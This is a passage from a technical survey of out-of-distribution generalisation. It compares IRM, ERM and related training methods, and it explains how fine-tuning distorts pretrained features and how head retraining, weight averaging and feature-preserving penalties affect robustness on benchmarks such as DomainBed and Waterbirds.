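| Wildlife photographs (macro F1) | 30.8 | 15.1 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
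| Wealth from satellite images (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cell images | 29.9 | 8.2 | 28.7 | 28.8 |

PAIR beats IRMv1 on all six datasets and ERM on four, although its gains over ERM on tissue slides and wealth are smaller than the variation between runs. It closes most of IRMv1's gap to ERM on wildlife and almost all of it on cell images, but does not beat ERM on either.

Most of this recovery is possible with penalty weights that stay fixed during training. On the cell images, IRMv1 alone scores 8.2 and V-REx alone 7.5, but the two together score 28.7 with fixed weights. Combining two penalties that each fail alone is unlikely to fix both, so the earlier runs probably used a poor penalty weight or schedule. IRM's worst benchmark results are therefore weaker evidence against its objective than they seem.

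### What the schedule means for a base model

Passes through the data are a misleading measure of how long an ERM stage lasts, because the number of updates per pass depends on the batch size. The original Colored MNIST code used full batches, so 100 passes were only 100 updates. With batches of 32, a single pass over 50,000 images gives more than 1,500 updates. An engineer who can't fit 100 passes of ERM into a five-pass fine-tuning run could therefore still fit in 100 updates.

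It is better to time the penalty by what the network can already do. A base model has useful features from the start, but a new head does not yet make useful predictions, so a strong penalty can keep the head's output nearly constant. It would make sense to train the head with ERM first, then add the penalty while the network still makes training errors. With a small dataset and full fine-tuning, there may be little time between the head becoming useful and the training errors disappearing. A longer ERM stage also gives training more time to change the pretrained features.

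None of these experiments varied the length of the ERM stage on a pretrained network. The runs with frozen rich features come closest, because their OOD losses trained only a head. These losses worked well on Colored MNIST and did about as well as ERM on tissue slides.

### How better training raised the ERM baseline

Too little training can affect ERM as well. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy on held-out data from the training environments was often still rising when DomainBed's runs stopped. It kept the ordinary loss but improved the rest of the training procedure for a ResNet-50, one change at a time. The table gives mean accuracy (%) on new environments across the five larger DomainBed datasets.

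| Change | Mean accuracy after the change |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 63.7 |
| Average the weights over the training run | 66.0 |
| Retrain with the validation data included | 66.5 |
| Train the new head before the other layers | 67.3 |
| Train until validation accuracy stops improving | 67.6 |
| Start from better ImageNet weights | 68.9 |

Longer training contributes only 0.3 points of the total 5.2-point gain. In a separate test, removing the automatic training length from the complete recipe lowered the score by 0.5 points. Longer training may also make weight averaging more effective, because the averaged networks differ more.

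The better ImageNet weights came from AugMix, which trains a network to give consistent answers for distorted versions of an image. High ImageNet accuracy did not reliably indicate good starting weights. One set scored 80.4% on ImageNet but led to 62.3% accuracy in new environments, while the standard set scored 76.1% and led to 66.6%.

With a vision transformer (ViT-B), ERM++ raised mean accuracy from 61.1% to 78.6%. The best version started from DINOv2, but starting from CLIP also gave 76.9%, so the gain does not depend on DINOv2. More training steps cannot be the main reason for the gain either, because Teterwak and colleagues did not raise the step limit for the transformer, which overfits easily. They updated only its attention layers, which gave 1.6 points more than updating every layer.

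A weak baseline can make another method look better than it is. MIRO, which keeps features close to their pretrained state, scored 68.1% when combined with weight averaging, 3.9 points above an earlier ERM result. ERM++ scored 68.9%, and adding MIRO to it gained only 0.5 points. But ERM++ used better starting weights, and from the standard weights it scored 67.6%, half a point below MIRO with weight averaging.

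An undertrained OOD method can also look worse than it is. For example, IRM's deficit on DomainNet almost disappeared when Yu and colleagues trained for longer and used a different base model. A fair comparison requires training both methods until they stop improving and applying any general improvement, such as weight averaging, to both. Teterwak and colleagues did not test IRM with their recipe, but Vuong and colleagues found that IRM still trailed ERM when both used weight averaging.

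### Whether more data or training lets OOD losses overtake ERM

More examples clearly helped IRM on Colored MNIST, where it was already far ahead of ERM. With BERT and the shared-word shortcut, Dranker and colleagues found that IRM overtook ERM only at the largest dataset size. More varied environments also let IRM overtake ERM in Zheng and Teng's experiment. In all these cases, the training data contained a shortcut that misled the model at test time.

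Without such a shortcut, extra data or training steps have mostly helped IRM match ERM, not beat it. The two methods perform almost equally on tissue slides, and a shortage of examples can't explain this because there are about 300,000 training images. With a better training schedule, IRM clearly outperformed ERM at classifying land use from satellite images, so poor optimisation may be hiding a real advantage on some tasks.

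Qiao and Low also compared OOD methods with ERM on real datasets, using pretrained models and added label noise. In their synthetic experiments, label noise had hurt ERM more than IRM, V-REx or GroupDRO. On the real data, they found no clear evidence that the OOD methods did better, and they suggest that shortcuts may harm ERM less in practice than in synthetic tests.

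## How fine-tuning damages features the base model already has

Freezing the base model did surprisingly well in several earlier comparisons, such as the one on tissue slides. This may be because the base model often already computes the features that a new environment requires, so an OOD loss adds little. Fine-tuning the whole network, with either ERM or IRM, may then do harm by overwriting those features.

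### Networks that rely on a shortcut still learn the right features

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) fine-tunes an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on versions of Waterbirds. It then tests each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%).

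| Training images whose background matches the bird | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The training data for the network in the last row had no images of waterbirds on land, and the network misclassifies most such images. When the background is removed, it recognises birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. It has learned what the birds look like, but its classification head gives too much weight to the background.

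If so, a new head should be enough to fix the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one as follows:

1. Fine-tune the whole network with ERM, then discard the head.
2. From a small held-out set, draw equally many examples of each group (each combination of label and spurious attribute).
3. Freeze the features and train a new linear head on these examples, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
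4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten random draws and average the heads.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on four datasets.

| Dataset | Shortcut | ERM | GroupDRO | ERM with a new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Negation words | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| Toxic comments | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

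The new head brings ERM close to GroupDRO or slightly above it, except on the sentence pairs. GroupDRO needs group labels for the whole training set and uses the held-out set only to choose settings. The new head needs group labels only for the held-out set, but it trains on that set.

### Better features or a better head?

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether GroupDRO learns better features than ERM. They trained whole networks with different methods, then gave each network a new head in the same way. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with the original heads was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for GroupDRO. With new heads, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for GroupDRO. Across six image and text datasets, no group-aware method beat ERM by more than one or two points once the networks had new heads. The best GroupDRO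 runs gained nothing from a new head, so GroupDRO's advantage came from its head, not its features.

The choice of base model mattered much more. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 reached 88.2% with only a new head trained and 92.9% after fine-tuning. ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on the larger ImageNet, reached 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. This is an unusually easy case because the larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. On CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, fine-tuning improved the features of every model tested.

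Izmailov and colleagues did not test IRM or CORAL. GroupDRO only reweights the ordinary loss, while CORAL changes the features directly, so their result may not apply to CORAL.

### The same test on DomainBed

The shortcuts in these datasets also appear in the test data, but in different proportions. DomainBed instead tests networks on new styles and places. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on DomainBed's training environments and froze the features. They then trained a linear head on labelled images from all environments, including the test environment. They call this "cheating" because a real user would not have the test labels.

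The cheating head was about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods. It usually came close to the accuracy of a whole network trained on all the environments, though it was about five points behind in a few cases. The ERM features were therefore good enough, but the existing methods lacked a head that worked in the new environment. A cheating head on the original ImageNet features was less accurate, so fine-tuning with ERM added useful features to this base model.

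Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained heads without cheating. Their own method, DARE, rescales the features of each environment to have the same covariance before fitting the head $\beta$:

$$\min_\beta \sum_{e} \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{softmax}\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf 1\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $x$ is a frozen feature vector, $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are the mean and covariance of the features in environment $e$, and $k$ is the number of classes. The constraint requires each environment's average feature vector to give every class the same probability, so that a shift in the average favours no class. At test time, DARE uses the average of the training environments' rescaling matrices. The table gives accuracy (%), averaged over the held-out environments.

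| Method for the head | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.9 | 83.9 | 66.0 | 40.1 |
| ERM, equal weight per environment | 78.1 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 41.9 |
| IRM | 77.6 | 84.1 | 67.0 | 42.0 |
| GroupDRO | 78.1 | 84.1 | 67.3 | 40.2 |
| DARE | 77.7 | 84.9 | 69.2 | 42.4 |

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained the whole network on DomainNet, IRM was far behind ERM, by 5 to 10 points in some environments. With frozen features, IRM was about two points ahead on average. This is what we would expect if IRM had damaged the features in the earlier runs, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that IRM may instead be harder to optimise in a deep network. In another study, longer training removed most of IRM's deficit, which supports the optimisation explanation.

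IRM's lead over ERM probably does not come from invariance either. Its objective weights every environment equally, and ERM with the same weighting does about as well as IRM on all four datasets.

### How a new head distorts the features

Fine-tuning usually starts with good features and a random or zero head, and both change at once. Kumar and colleagues analysed what happens next in a linear network with two layers, $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the head. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their labels in $Y$, the squared error is $L=\|XB^\top v-Y\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to $B$ is

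$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X.$$

Let $u$ be a direction orthogonal to every training input, so that $Xu=0$. Then $(\nabla_B L)\,u=0$, so training never changes the features $Bu$. It changes the features only along directions in the span of those inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change *feature distortion*.

This step of the argument holds for IRMv1, V-REx, GroupDRO and CORAL as well as for squared error. These losses depend on $B$ only through the features of the training inputs, so their gradients are zero along $u$. In this model, none of them can adjust the unseen directions to match the ones that training has changed.

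A small example shows why the mismatch causes errors. Suppose the right answer is $x_1+x_2$ and the base model's only feature is also $x_1+x_2$, so the best head weight $v$ is 1. In the adaptation data, $x_2$ is always 0. A linear probe learns $v=1$ and is right on every input.

Now fine-tune both layers, starting from $v=0$. The feature becomes $b_1x_1+x_2$, since the coefficient of $x_2$ cannot change. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $b_1^2-v^2$ at its starting value of 1, and training stops when $vb_1=1$. This gives $v\approx0.786$ and $b_1\approx1.272$, so the network computes

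$$\hat y = x_1+0.786\,x_2.$$

It fits the adaptation data perfectly, but for an input with $x_1=0$ its answer is 21% too small. If the head starts at 2 instead, the coefficient of $x_2$ ends up at about 1.82, and the answer for the same input is 82% too large. If the head starts at 1, the training error is already zero and nothing changes.

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error for new inputs in the general linear case:

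$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_*\|)}{(1+\|w_*\|)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

Here $\varphi$ measures how far the starting head is from the best one, $\epsilon$ measures the error in the pretrained features, and the angle $\theta$ compares those features with the directions missing from the adaptation data. The number of features is $k$, the correct weights are $w_*$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest variation in any direction of the new data. The lower bound is high when the features are good and the starting head is bad. It holds at every moment of training, so stopping early does not avoid it. If the pretrained features are poor, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

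### Training the head first

The analysis suggests the simple remedy of training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of Kumar and colleagues' networks.

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

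Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. Most of its average lead comes from three shifts (DomainNet and two difficult ImageNet test sets), where it was 18 to 24 points ahead. Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators had tried to match the original test data as closely as possible. This fits the theory, which predicts harm only for inputs unlike the adaptation data.

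When Kumar and colleagues chose each method's stopping point and learning rate by its accuracy on the OOD test data, fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing. They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of each image in Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for OOD images. Probing before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about a seventeenth.

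In a real network, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The linear model correctly predicts that the features of familiar images move further, but it predicts a larger difference, so it is only a rough guide to the cause.

Training the head first doesn't always work this well. On OpenCLIP, it improved on ERM by less than a point, perhaps because a high learning rate damages the features even when the head starts out good.

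In Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the cheating head recovered most of the information needed for the test environment, which no linear head could have done if ERM had erased it. With a ResNet-50, then, the main problem after fine-tuning is that the learned head doesn't suit the features of new images. Fine-tuning can do more damage to a CLIP model, because its original features already work well in many styles.

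### An advantage that fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured accuracy after every pass through the data. More accurate networks are usually more accurate on new data as well, so they measured only the part that this trend does not explain, which they call *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

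The function $\beta$ predicts a network's OOD accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy, based on many other networks. For instance, a network that scores 90% on CIFAR-10 should score about 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1. If it scores 82% on CIFAR-10.1, its effective robustness is the difference, about 2.5 points.

Effective robustness is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts. Networks trained from random weights had almost none at any stage of training. In pretrained networks, it rose during fine-tuning, peaked, and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and sculptures, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Larger and more varied pretraining data gave a higher peak.

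During this decline, the pretrained network lost its lead in OOD accuracy over other networks with the same in-distribution accuracy, but its own OOD accuracy continued to rise along with its in-distribution accuracy. Stopping at the peak would therefore give a network that is unusually robust for its accuracy but less accurate on both kinds of data than one trained for longer.

Forgetting does not seem to cause the loss of effective robustness. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the training kept that accuracy at 63% but did not increase effective robustness. Freezing the features did not preserve effective robustness either. CLIP had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2 when used zero-shot but none with a linear probe. Both use identical features, so at least in that case the loss must come from the new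 head.

### Methods that keep the model close to its starting point

If fine-tuning causes the harm, limiting how far it moves the weights should help. The simplest way is to add a penalty $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) includes this penalty as one of its baselines.

Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, argue formally for such gentle fine-tuning. They treat the model as a random draw from a distribution and prove that its error on any sufficiently varied test data is at most its training error plus $2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the distance between that distribution before and after fine-tuning. However, they assume that the model guesses every label equally often before fine-tuning. Reducing its training error by some amount then requires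 $\delta$ to be at least that amount, so the bound never falls below the error of random guessing. The case for gentle fine-tuning therefore depends on experiments.

**A penalty on the features.** MIRO, introduced in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (2022), compares features instead of weights. If $z$ is an image's current feature vector and $z^0$ its vector in the frozen base model, the penalty is

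$$\lambda\sum_j\left[\log\sigma_j^2+\frac{(z_j-z_j^0)^2}{\sigma_j^2}\right],$$

averaged over the training images, with a learned tolerance $\sigma_j$ for each feature. A feature that the task needs to change can get a larger tolerance, at the price of a larger first term. Training can then adapt a few features a lot while holding the others in place.

MIRO's reported gain over ERM was 1.7 points with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and 12.6 points with a CLIP transformer. Most of the 12.6 points probably came from poor settings for ERM, which scored only 61.1% with CLIP. In a later comparison, ERM scored 72.2% and MIRO scored 73.7%. The larger gain with CLIP is therefore weak evidence that preserving features matters more when the features are better.

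**Averaging weights.** The WiSE-FT method, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, mixes the zero-shot weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

In the two-variable example above, averaging the weights of the correct starting network ($v=1$, $b_1=1$) and the fine-tuned one ($v=0.786$, $b_1=1.272$) gives a network that computes about $1.01x_1+0.89x_2$. The error on the unfamiliar input falls from 21% to 11%, while the error on familiar inputs is about 1%. For a model pretrained without captions, a mix with $\alpha=0.8$ raised accuracy on shifted data by 2.2 points over fine-tuning and kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points.

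An equal mix of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights is usually close to the best choice. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports an exception for its own training method, possibly because the method moves the fine-tuned weights out of the low-loss region they normally share with the pretrained weights. A mixture of the two can then be worse than either.

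Other methods average weights without using the original ones. *SelfReg* (2021) gives the formula for averaging along a single training run, where $\omega_t$ are the weights at step $t$, $m$ is the first step used and $c$ the interval between copies:

$$\omega_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\omega_{m+ic}$$

*SWAD* (2021) copies the weights much more often. Its rationale is that the average tends to lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that solutions in flat regions generalise better to new environments. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) instead averages the weights of separately trained models, which differ more from one another.

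**Updating very few weights.** Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, use environment labels to decide which weights to train:

1. Consider only one linear layer in each block of the transformer, and freeze everything else.
2. On a small sample from each environment $i$, compute the gradient $g_{ij}$ of the ordinary loss for each weight $j$ of the base model.
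3. Keep a weight only if $|g_{ij}|$ is among the largest in every environment.
4. Compute $\sum_i(g_{ij}-\bar g_j)^2$ for the remaining weights, where $\bar g_j$ is the average gradient over environments, and drop those for which it is above average.
5. Train the selected weights with ERM.

Step 3 removes weights that matter in only one environment, and step 4 removes weights that training on different environments would move in different directions. The best version for CLIP raised average accuracy on the five larger DomainBed datasets from 72.2% to 76.4%.

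On PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, the method trained between 500 and 4,700 of the model's 86 million weights and averaged 88.2%, compared with 85.0% for full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters, which don't use the environments, reached 87.4%, so training fewer weights is enough to get three quarters of the gain. The remaining 0.8 points may come from the selection rule, or from searching many settings for each dataset.

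### Unfamiliar inputs and biased data

Preserving features helps only if the base model treats new inputs correctly. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of failure. A classifier trained on daytime photographs may fail on night-time ones because they are unfamiliar. A classifier trained on data in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors may fail on a dog indoors, even though it has seen such images, because the data is biased.

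They prove that pretraining affects only the first kind in logistic regression. Suppose the training inputs span a subspace $W$ and the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then ends at

$$\hat w=w^*+\text{proj}_{W^\perp}\,w_{\text{init}},$$

where $w^*$ depends only on the adaptation data. The second term is the part of the starting weights at right angles to those data. Better pretraining can improve the answers for inputs outside $W$. For inputs inside $W$, such as a dog indoors, the adaptation data fully determine the answer.

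Cohen-Wang and colleagues found mostly similar results with modified ImageNet images. They compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch that had the same in-distribution accuracy. The pretrained networks did much better when the test images had a tint absent from training or were upside down. They had almost no advantage when a tint predicted the label in training but not at test, or when only the frequencies of the labels changed.

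The rule has exceptions. Izmailov and colleagues found that ERM alone reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a strong ConvNeXt model, compared with 68.8% with a ResNet-50. As with BERT and the planted markers, the shortcut adds less when the base model is stronger. On CelebA, however, none of their 78 networks exceeded 51% worst-group accuracy before the head was retrained.

The distinction between unfamiliar inputs and biased data helps explain IRM's results. DomainBed's photographic datasets mainly test unfamiliar inputs. The pretrained features provide direct information about such inputs, but an invariance penalty on the training images does not. Colored MNIST and the planted word markers test biased data, the problem IRM was designed for.

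*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* makes a similar distinction. It links the variance between trained models to new kinds of input, and their shared bias to changes in the relation between features and labels. Averaging weights reduces variance, so it should help mainly with unfamiliar inputs. This rule has exceptions too, since averaging weights over a training run also helped BERT with planted shortcuts.

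Group-aware methods can help with biased data because they change what the model learns from it ($w^*$ in the theorem). Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, so misclassifying them adds little to the average loss that ERM minimises. GroupDRO raises their weight while their loss is high, and retraining the head on balanced groups raises their share to 25%. Neither method needs new features if the base model already recognises the birds.

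Pretraining and group balancing can therefore complement each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined them on satellite images from later years and measured performance on the worst region. Starting from CLIP improved robustness, as did retraining the head on data balanced across regions, and doing both improved it most. The two changes mostly corrected errors on different images.

They also tried removing the bias from the adaptation data. For hair colour in CelebA, they edited photographs of women to make a second version of each with the opposite hair colour, so that nothing else in the picture predicted the label. CLIP fine-tuned on only 64 of these images was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA, and its accuracy remained high. Networks trained from scratch needed many more edited images to reach a similar accuracy, partly because they generalised less well from women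 to men. This approach requires no group labels, but it does require an editing tool that changes only the hair.
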